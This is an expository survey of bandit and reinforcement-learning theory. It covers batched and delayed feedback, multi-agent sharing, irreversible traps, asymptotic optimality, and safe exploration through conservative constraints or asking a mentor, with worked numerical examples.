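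An agent can't achieve logarithmic regret with too few batches. For a given smallest gap, regret with M batches grows with T^(1/M), where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, this factor is 100 with three batches, 10 with six and 2 with twenty. If each batch is ten times as long as the one before, the agent may gather enough evidence against an arm early in a batch but have to keep pulling it until the batch ends. Gao and colleagues proved that logarithmic regret requires at least about log T/log log T batches and that about log T are enough. Leaving out constants, these are roughly 5 and 14 for a million steps. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), deciding separately at every step instead of in about log T batches improves regret by only a constant factor.

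*Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) proves that, as T grows without limit, three batches are enough on average to achieve the best possible logarithmic regret, and that no strategy can achieve it with fewer. The first batch estimates the gaps, the second collects as much evidence as those gaps require, and the third uses the best arm. This result is compatible with the bound of Gao and colleagues, which covers gaps that may be too small for the first batch to measure. Ren, Jin and Xu keep the gaps fixed while T grows, so even a first batch that is a tiny share of the run eventually becomes long enough to measure them. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (2023) has a similar result for finding the best arm, where three batches are enough on average as the permitted chance of error shrinks to zero.

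### Review dates the agent cannot choose

A hospital's ethics board may decide when the doctor can look at her data. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies schedules imposed from outside in this way. Qiao and Wu measure the difficulty of a schedule by α, the largest ratio between the length of a batch and the number of steps before it. If no batch is much longer than all the steps before it, the ordinary regret rates still hold, up to logarithmic factors.

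Suppose the doctor can review her results each time the number of patients doubles, until she has treated 10,000, and then cannot review them again until she has treated a million. The last batch is 99 times as long as everything before it, so α is 99. The worst-case rate is √(αKT), about ten times the usual one. Regret at a given gap can increase by a larger factor. Qiao and Wu's guarantee grows as α², and they constructed a case in which every strategy's regret grows at least as fast as α^1.5.

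Sometimes the arm determines when the agent can switch. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (Hira, Boone and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must stay with an arm until it receives a certain signal, as a transmitter might have to finish a message before changing channels. If the average wait for the signal has a fixed limit, the restriction disappears from the regret bounds over long runs. The arms' hidden states are a bigger problem, because an arm may have to run for many steps before it shows its long-run reward. Agents that rarely switch can achieve logarithmic regret if they know in advance a limit on how large this effect can be, but not otherwise.

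### Results that arrive late

Patients usually arrive in a steady stream, not in batches. Suppose 100,000 patients arrive each year for ten years, and the doctor learns each result a year after treatment. One treatment cures 60% and the other 50%, and at first each is equally likely to be the better one. During the first year she has no results, so whatever she does, she loses 5,000 cures on average. With immediate results, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of 68 cures for the same million patients.

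This loss occurs once and doesn't keep growing. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that if each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, delay adds at most

Σₐ Δₐ · E[Gₐ]

to the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Here Δₐ is the gap of arm a, and Gₐ is the largest number of results for that arm that are outstanding at any one time. For the doctor, the extra regret is at most 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000 cures, even if she continues for a century.

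Their method stores results as they arrive and runs the ordinary algorithm on them. When the algorithm selects an arm, it gets a stored result for that arm if there is one. Otherwise the agent keeps pulling the arm until a result for it comes in. It doesn't matter which pull a result came from, because all of an arm's results have the same distribution.

This argument assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the result. In a cancer trial, deaths during the year become known before anyone can count as a one-year survivor, so the earliest data make a treatment look worse than it is. The doctor can avoid this by ignoring each patient's result until the full year has passed.

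The regret that delay adds also doesn't have to grow with the number of unknowns. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) proves that in a linear bandit, this added regret is at most of the order of the largest average delay, however many features the actions have. A doctor testing combinations of 20 drugs therefore has about the same limit on the regret from delay as one comparing two.

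Delay increases regret more when an adversary sets the rewards, because the rewards may have changed again by the time the agent learns of a change. Regret here is measured against the best fixed arm. Joulani and colleagues handled a delay of d steps by running d + 1 copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy receives its last result before it acts again. For a standard bandit algorithm, this multiplies the regret bound by about √d, and they didn't know whether a better method existed.

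György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe how later work settled the question. The unavoidable regret is of order

max{√(KT), √(dT ln K)}

With ten arms, a million steps and a delay of 1,000 steps, the first term is about 3,200 and the second about 48,000. The older guarantee was of order √(dKT ln K), or about 152,000. Delay and the number of arms contribute separately instead of multiplying each other, but the regret from delay still grows with √T. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) gives an algorithm that achieves the optimal rate for delays of any length without knowing them in advance. The algorithm can also ignore a few extremely late results, so that one missing result doesn't weaken the bound for the whole run.

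### Sharing results among copies

Copies that share results can divide the regret from exploration among them. Kar, Poor and Cui (2011), in *Bandit Problems in Networks*, studied N agents of which only one can see its own rewards and pass on what it learns. They proved that the average regret per agent can fall to 1/N of the Lai–Robbins bound, but no lower. If 100 hospitals each treat a million patients, and one experiments while the others use its results, the formula gives an average regret of 0.68 cures per hospital instead of 68. The total is still 68, because the one hospital has to explore as much as it would alone.

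Sharing doesn't remove the effect of delay. In Cesa-Bianchi (2016), *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, agents receive each other's results up to d steps late while an adversary sets the rewards. If every agent can reach every other within d steps, the guaranteed regret per agent is of order

√((d + 1 + K/N) · T ln K)

With 100 arms and a delay of nine steps, ten agents reduce this bound to 43% of its value for a single agent. A hundred agents reduce it to 32%, and no number of agents can bring it below 30%, because adding agents shrinks only the K/N term.

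Copies can also find the best arm sooner if they exchange data often. *Distributed Linear Bandits for Freshness-Aware Preprocessing in MEC-Enabled Digital Twin Networks* (2026) simulates servers that look for the best of several similar options. One server needed 7,323 time steps on average, two needed 3,746, four needed 1,943 and eight needed 1,052, about a seventh as many as one server.

With few exchanges, the benefit is much smaller. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, studied N copies of an agent that share results only between rounds, though each copy can respond to its own results within a round. If the copies have a fixed amount of time, R rounds make them N^((R−1)/R) times as fast as a single agent, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, 10,000 copies gain nothing with one round and are about 100 times as fast with two, 460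 times with three and 1,000 times with four. A speedup close to N requires the number of rounds to grow at least as fast as ln N/ln ln N, and about ln N rounds are enough.

In the hard problems used to prove this bound, roughly half the arms have a success rate of 25%, a quarter have 37.5%, an eighth have 43.75%, and so on towards 50%. A single agent can quickly drop the worst half and spend its time on the arms that are hard to tell apart. No copy has enough evidence to do this alone, so the copies have to pool their results to find out which arms to drop, and then pool them again for the next group.

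The copies may need more rounds if they must reach a given level of confidence, however long it takes. The number of rounds they need then grows nearly in proportion to ln(1/Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. Tao and colleagues conclude that knowing the right amount of time in advance can save rounds. A related problem arises when rewards depend on the patient's characteristics and the agent has only a few batches. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) proves that not knowing how difficult such a problem is unavoidably multiplies the agent's regret by a factor that grows as a power of T, because no choice of batch sizes suits every level of difficulty.

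All of these copies work on the same problem. *Parallel Best Arm Identification in Heterogeneous Environments* (2022) proves that they need more rounds of communication if they face different environments, as hospitals with different patients do, and must find the arm that is best overall.

### When each stage depends on the one before

Parallel trials help least when the agent has to master one stage of a task before it can test the next. Huang and colleagues studied this for MDPs with episodes of H steps in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their setting, the agent deploys a policy for many episodes and sees the results only afterwards. This happens in fields such as healthcare and education, where a new policy may need months of safety checks but thousands of people can use it at once after its release.

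Their bounds are for linear MDPs, which have d features and are among the easier large environments to learn. If every deployed policy is deterministic, the agent needs on the order of dH deployments in the worst case, because each one explores only a few of about dH independent directions. With ten features and 100 steps, that is 1,000. An agent that can mix policies at random explores more directions at once, but with n episodes per deployment it still needs at least on the order of

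H / log_d(nH)

deployments. In the same example, this is about 12 for a million episodes per deployment and 7 for a trillion, leaving out constants. A million times as much data therefore saves less than half of the rounds.

The logarithm arises because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. In a combination lock with visible progress and four options per step, a million copies can try every continuation for only nine steps at a time. Huang and colleagues describe an "information boundary" that each deployment moves forward by a few steps. Beyond it, the agent has too little data to choose a policy that gets much further. Their example is a treatment in several stages, which patients may leave if an early stage doesn't work. The doctor then has too few patients in the later stages to learn how to treat them, however many begin the treatment.

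Although the number of deployments grows with H, Huang and colleagues point to earlier work in which long episodes require hardly more samples than a bandit. They also gave an algorithm that learns one step of the episode at a time and needs about H deployments, so the lower bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor. The number of episodes the algorithm needs per deployment depends on how hard the states are to reach.

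The bound may not hold if the agent can start in states from every part of the task, or if it can reach all states within a few steps. For example, a doctor might recruit patients at every stage of a disease and study the stages in parallel. But in the video game Breakout, a player can't practice with a nearly empty wall before learning to knock out most of the bricks.

Even if a few rounds are enough, the number needed may grow with the dimension of the problem. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for problems with d-dimensional linear function approximation, an agent limited to a number of samples polynomial in d needs at least on the order of log log d rounds. This bound grows extremely slowly, but it means that no fixed number of rounds is enough for all such problems.

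### Rounds times delay

Let the delay be the time from the start of a trial to its result, and suppose that a limited number of trials can run at once. Then

calendar time ≥ delay × max(necessary rounds, necessary trials / trials at once)

Suppose that learning a treatment with many stages takes at least 10,000 patients and 12 rounds, and that each result takes a year. The doctor needs at least 1,000 years if she treats ten patients at a time, 100 years with 100 at a time, and 12 years with 1,000. Treating more than 1,000 at a time saves time only if it reduces the number of rounds, and for tasks like those of Huang and colleagues, that number falls very slowly as patients are added.

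A shorter delay reduces the minimum time proportionally. If a blood test after one month reliably predicted the result after a year, the 12 rounds could take one year. In a simulator that returned results after one second, they could take 12 seconds, but the results would be useful to the doctor only if they also held for real patients.

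## Actions that cannot be undone

In nearly all the problems so far, the doctor could recover from a bad choice. If she gives one patient the worse treatment, she loses a tenth of a cure on average and can give the next patient the better one. But suppose she loses her license after one bad prescription. She never cures another patient, so she can't use what she learned from the mistake. A trap is a state like this, from which the agent can never get back to good reward, and entering one is a catastrophe.

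### Why regret guarantees need recovery

Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory about sequential decisions assumes, openly or not, that the agent can recover from any error. In a bandit, bounded rewards are enough to ensure this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, trying each of the K arms once adds at most K to the regret. In an MDP, one action can affect every later reward, so researchers also assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can return to good states.

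*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) lists several versions of the assumption that the agent can recover from a bad action. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can reach any state from any other whatever policy it follows. In a communicating MDP, the kind Boone and Maillard studied, for any two states there is a policy that leads from the first to the second. A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that every policy eventually leaves for good. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) uses weakly communicating MDPs because no regret guarantee is possible for MDPs in general, where the agent may be unable to reach the best states from its current one.

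### The Heaven or Hell problem

Osband and Van Roy use an MDP with three states to show what goes wrong without such an assumption. The agent starts in one state and has two actions. One leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always 0. The agent can't leave either place, and it has no way to know in advance which action is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

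Suppose the agent chooses action 1 with probability p. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if action 1 leads to heaven and pT if action 2 does. The average over these two worlds is

½ · (1 − p)T + ½ · pT = T/2

This holds for every p, so every strategy has regret of at least T/2 in one of the two worlds. No strategy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action is which.

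A single step in the Heaven or Hell problem reveals the missing information, but the agent can no longer use it. If the agent could switch after that step, the problem would be a noise-free bandit with two arms, and the expected regret would be 0.5 however long the run. Because the agent cannot switch, the expected regret over a million steps is 500,000. Earlier lower bounds came instead from evidence that accumulates slowly.

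If the agent could restart after every T steps, it would lose T/2 on average in the first run and nothing in later ones. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) suggests measuring regret over many starts in environments like this, and conjectures that this regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of separate regions where the agent can get stuck.

A safe option doesn't always help either. Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that can abstain in each new situation, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward of at most 1 but with no limit on the loss. The agent knows that acting is good in one familiar situation and that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Suppose L is 1, the run has 1,000 steps, and every situation the agent meets is 1,000 units from the familiar one. The reward for acting in these situations could be 1 or −999.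 If the agent never acts, it misses out on a total reward of 1,000 when the reward for acting is 1. If it acts even once, it loses at least 999 when the reward is −999. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected regret is at least about 500 whether or not it ever acts.

In Liaw and Plaut's proof, the situations become less familiar as the run length T grows. If the situations instead come from a fixed distribution, a cautious strategy can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T.

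### What a prior changes

In practice, an agent usually has some clue about which action is dangerous. Suppose it believes with 99.9% probability that action 1 leads to heaven. It should choose action 1, and its regret averaged over its own beliefs is 0.001 × T, or 1,000 over a million steps, compared with 500,000 at even odds. But this average still grows in proportion to T, and if the belief is wrong, the agent's actual regret is one million.

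In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent makes its only important decision before it has any data, so it can't correct a mistaken prior the way a good strategy does in an ordinary bandit. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this to criticize a proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's discounted reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. If the prior gives 99.9% of the weight to one particular Heaven or Hell world, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Swapping heaven and hell in that world drops the highest-scoring agents below 0.001.

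### Many small risks

An agent that keeps trying new things faces a milder version of this problem many times. Suppose it tries 100 untested actions, each with an independent 1% chance of ruin. Its chance of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of ruin reaches about 50% after 69 actions, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 actions, the agent would have to keep the risk of each to about 0.1% or less.

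These figures depend on the risks being independent. If a single unknown fact made all 100 actions safe or all of them ruinous, with a 1% chance that they were ruinous, the agent would have a 99% chance of surviving all 100. An agent can also explore forever and still be likely to survive if the risks shrink quickly enough. With risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, the total chance of ruin is at most 2%. But if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, the chance of survival tends to zero.

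*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests learning algorithms in environments where the experimenter can vary how reversible mistakes are. As mistakes became harder to reverse, every algorithm that had to learn without resets ended up trapped, including several designed for safety, while those with resets kept learning. Some algorithms learned to return to the starting position, which worked when mistakes were easy to reverse but not when no available action was strong enough to get the agent out.

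### Optimality from where the agent stands

Since an agent can't guarantee low regret from the start, one might ask only that it eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. Lattimore and Hutter formalized this as asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, with probability 1,

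V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0

Here hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, and V* is the value of the best policy from that point on. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the difference tend to zero on average over time.

Both values start from the same history, including any mistakes the agent has made. An agent in hell gets no reward, but neither would the best policy if it started there, so the difference is zero. The agent's regret is T when measured from the start, but it has none after the first step when measured from its own position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that even an agent that immediately destroys itself meets the definition.

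*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which asymptotic optimality also ensures low regret from the start. The paper compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values at step t tends to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, and under some conditions on the discounting, every asymptotically optimal agent has regret that grows more slowly than T. If there are traps, regret can grow in proportion to T even for an agent that knows the environment perfectly, because discounting may lead it to accept a permanent loss later for a small gain now.

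### Why the agent must try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weak requirement in any one environment, but a very demanding one across all computable environments. A computable environment is one whose observations and rewards a computer program could generate, and it may include randomness, traps or changing rules. In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter constructed an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every such environment, provided the agent doesn't become more farsighted over time. It explores more often when it expects to learn more.

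In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) then proved what such a guarantee means for the agent's survival. They make one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven. Under this assumption, no course of action can bring the agent's value close to 1, which would mean nearly maximal reward forever. Maximal rewards may still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill almost all of the future that the agent cares about.

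The first result is that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every plan that a program could carry out. From any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will follow each such plan infinitely many times, for any chosen number of steps in a row.

The proof uses a confusing alternative. Suppose the plan is a single action, and the agent tries it 1,000 times in some recurring situation and then never again. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the 1,001st attempt, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could generate this world too, so the guarantee covers it. The agent never makes the 1,001st attempt, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both worlds. By the No Heaven assumption, its value doesn't approach 1. But in the second world it could have a value of 1 whenever the situation recurs, by trying the action once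 more. So it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The argument works for any number of past attempts, and an induction extends it to longer plans.

In the Lai–Robbins proof, the alternative was a treatment with a slightly higher cure rate, and every failure was evidence against it. But no number of failures is evidence against a world in which the next attempt will be different. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The child never did, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

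The main theorem follows from this result. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to a recognizable situation where a fixed plan would cause the event with probability at least ε > 0. The agent carries out this plan repeatedly, and the chance that the event hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which the event happens or opportunities for it become rare.

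### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

The paper's title refers to the event that the agent is destroyed. Cohen and colleagues leave destruction undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If the agent isn't destroyed, its destruction must become inaccessible, and they call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that a person or an autopilot with no way of destroying itself must have lost much of its normal ability, although the term wouldn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway.

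The formal condition for being "incapacitated" is weaker than the word suggests. An agent that had permanently fenced off every cliff would meet it. So would an agent whose risk from each attempt kept falling towards zero, because no fixed ε would then be a lower bound on that risk. The theorem also sets no time limit, so it doesn't give the probability that the agent survives a run of a given length.

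Cohen and colleagues simulated three asymptotically optimal agents on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 at every step forever. The sources of positive reward were at least five moves from the start, and an agent that walks through five unknown cells has only a 33% chance of avoiding every trap. All three agents, one of which used Thompson sampling, soon fell into traps as they explored. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better.

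### Which agents the theorem covers

The theorem applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable world, including worlds in which an action that has failed 1,000 times leads to heaven on the next attempt. An agent that rules out such worlds in advance can stop trying the action, but it has no guarantee if the true world is one of them.

An agent can also stop exploring without ruling anything out, if it accepts that it will do badly in some unlikely worlds. The Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward under the agent's prior, does this. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this step never comes. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step. At the start, the uncertain action has a 25% chance of giving 1 immediately, and trying it once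 raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the chance that the action will ever give 1 is only about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the change comes at step 200, the agent will get only half of the available reward from then on.

This agent is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The same is true of AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but according to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be.

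A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore survive by exploring too little. Leike and Hutter built a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on a world where departing from a certain policy leads to hell. While the agent follows that policy, it sees nothing that could count against this world, because the rest of the prior predicts the same observations. The agent keeps to the policy unless the policy's expected reward falls almost to zero. In a task that rewards the agent for each binary digit it predicts correctly, such a prior can keep it on a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

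This can't happen if the agent knows that its environment is an ergodic MDP, which contains no hell. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's proof that a Bayes-optimal agent in this class becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if it looks further and further ahead. They point out that adding more exploration in the class of all computable environments brings back the original danger, because the agent must then take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful. They leave open what would be a good optimality criterion for a generally intelligent agent.

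## Learning about dangerous actions without trying them

A doctor can learn that a dose is fatal without giving it to anyone, by reading the warning on the package or asking a colleague. An agent can similarly avoid traps if it already knows a safe policy or can ask someone who does. Relying on a safe policy limits how fast the agent can explore, and asking takes someone's time.

### Staying close to a known policy

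In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagined a company that wants to try new versions of its website but must never fall more than 10% below its current revenue. The company chooses between a default arm, whose mean reward μ₀ it knows from long use, and K alternatives. After every step t, its total expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, where α is the share of the default reward it may lose.

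The agent can meet this condition by saving up a budget. Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients, and the doctor may lose at most 10% of the cures it would have given. Each patient on the standard treatment adds 0.05 cures to her budget. An untested treatment might cure nobody, which would use up 0.45 cures, so she can try it on one patient after giving nine the standard treatment. If she may lose only 1%, she has to give 99 patients the standard treatment first. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, follows an ordinary bandit strategy whenever a pessimistic estimate of the budget allows it, and otherwise pulls the default arm.

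Up to logarithmic factors, this caution adds at most about K/(αμ₀) to the usual worst-case regret of √(KT). Wu and colleagues also proved that some such cost is unavoidable. For rewards with normal noise of variance 1, any strategy that meets the condition has a worst-case regret of at least about

max{K/(51αμ₀), √(KT)/7.2}

With ten alternatives, a million steps and a default mean of 0.5, the second term is 441 for any α. The first term is 4 if the agent may lose 10%, 388 if it may lose 0.1%, and 3,884 if it may lose 0.01%. Caution therefore raises the lower bound only when the permitted loss is below about 0.09%. The bound holds even if the agent only has to meet the condition at the end of the run.

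Caution adds less regret when the default is already good, because the agent loses little while it builds its budget. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) gives an algorithm for linear bandits in which the regret added by caution doesn't grow with time. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition, requiring every action's expected reward to be at least 1 − α times the default's. Under this condition, the doctor could no longer use good results from earlier patients to justify trying a treatment that might cure nobody. She would have to predict its effect from similar treatments, which is possible in a linear bandit because actions share features.

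All these conditions concern expected reward. One could also require that the reward an agent actually receives in an MDP never fall below what the default policy would have earned. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this desirable but impossible, since chance affects the reward of any policy.

A reward budget also offers no protection against traps. Constrained MDPs treat safety separately from reward, so the agent maximizes reward while keeping some other quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. If the agent knows from the start which actions would break the limit, it can avoid them. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), two recent algorithms for agents without this knowledge need a starting policy that stays below the limit with some room to spare, observations of the safety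 cost of the agent's actions, and an environment that resets periodically. The room to spare works like the doctor's budget, and the resets mean that no mistake is permanent.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied an agent that has no safe policy and no resets, but can ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows it what to do in the present situation. At each step t, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. The payoff μₜ of its action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving the whole run is therefore a product:

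μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

This makes the goal much stricter than in a bandit, where the average regret per step only needs to shrink towards zero. Suppose a run lasts T steps and the risk of dying at each step is 1/√T. Over 10,000 steps that is 1% per step, and the chance of survival is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. A longer run lowers both the risk per step and the chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to tend to zero as T grows. Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the agent's, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have low regret and still be unsafe.

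The agent never sees the payoffs. A driver who gets home safely doesn't learn whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. So the agent can learn only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor's action in situation x′ is π(x′), then using it in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

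L · (distance between x and x′)

compared with the mentor's own action in x. Similar situations therefore call for similar actions, and L sets how quickly an answer becomes unreliable with distance. Without such an assumption, a single departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal however familiar the situation looked.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalization, if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help tends to zero, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1, the highest possible value. In the worst case, the agent is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be sure to avoid.

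In this construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle and zero at the edges. The safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, because both actions are safe at the border. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about any other.

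Suppose L is 1, the run has a trillion steps, and the agent asks a million times. With a billion sections, it has answers for at most 0.1% of them and guesses in the rest. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 4 billion, but the agent makes about 500 billion wrong guesses. Its chance of survival is about e⁻¹²⁵, or less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. Knowing L and all the situations in advance wouldn't help, since the agent still wouldn't know which action is safe in each section.

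### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern across the sections. Plaut and colleagues also proved a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known, learnable class. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, a surgeon who operates on every tumor above some fixed size follows a policy from a class with VC dimension 1, and each answer narrows the range in which the cutoff can lie. For classes with a finite VC dimension, the situations must also come from distributions that aren't too concentrated, or an adversary could keep choosing tumors near the cutoff. This condition is unnecessary for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

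The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that gave the wrong answer, which limits how often it disagrees with the mentor. It then draws a policy according to the weights, but follows it only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation close to the current one, and otherwise asks. This rule limits the damage from each mistake. If L is 0.1 and the agent makes 100 mistakes, each within a distance of 0.001 of a suitable answer, the total added risk is at most 1%.

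Over T steps, for situations described by n numbers, total regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 1 and a million steps, these are about 0.01 and 100,000, leaving out constants. The agent can reduce its total risk in longer runs because it knows T and sets a stricter standard of similarity when T is larger. In longer runs it asks more questions in total, but on a smaller share of steps.

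### From safety to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may earn very little reward. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to MDPs with infinitely many states, where actions can be irreversible and the agent must also earn reward. They compare the agent's expected total reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state, so all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap counts toward its regret.

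Their proof has three steps, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next:

1. They start with any standard algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions when it sees every one of them. It still works if it sees the mentor's action on only k randomly chosen steps out of T, but it makes up to about T/k times as many mistakes.
2. The agent follows this algorithm in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. If familiar means within a distance ε of a suitable answer, each mistake adds a risk of at most Lε.
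3. Any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its small mistakes can change the probabilities of later states only slightly. Even if this lowers the reward at every later step, the regret is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem.

With suitable k and ε, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and each costs about T^(−2/(2n+2)). Multiplying these together and then by T gives a regret of order

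T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. The number of questions has the same exponent. Both therefore grow more slowly than T, but the difference becomes tiny when n is large. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Regret per step after a million steps | Steps until regret per step falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
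| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko had found exactly the same exponent for infinite-state MDPs in which the agent can always recover, so the traps do not cause it. The agent asks so often because it has to cover an n-dimensional space with answers, and the number it needs grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce this number.

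The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. On an X-ray, a 3-millimeter spot and a 3.1-millimeter spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, the agent would have to treat the two as very different. It must recognize every unfamiliar situation, and reliable methods for this don't yet exist. It doesn't, however, need to know L or have a full description of what makes situations similar.

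### Other kinds of help

Three earlier approaches make different assumptions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent hand single decisions to an advisor. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the agent specifies a policy and observes what happens when it is carried out. Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, and then proposed an agent called Mentee.

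| Approach | Environment | Guarantee | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states, with a measure of similarity | Nearly the mentor's reward from the start | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses | Nearly the best possible reward from the start | About the fourth root of the effective horizon |
| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | Finitely many states | "Active regret" of order √T in a large class of MDPs | About log T observed steps |
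| Mentee | Any computable environment | At least the mentor's reward in the long run, from wherever the agent then is | A share of steps that tends to zero |

Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best long-term action in every state. In a bandit, which has no traps, even an advisor who picks arms at random would qualify. The agent draws a hypothesis about the environment and the advisor from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, and otherwise lets the advisor act. It rules out hypotheses that have become very unlikely, so there is a small chance that it rules out the true one and enters a trap.

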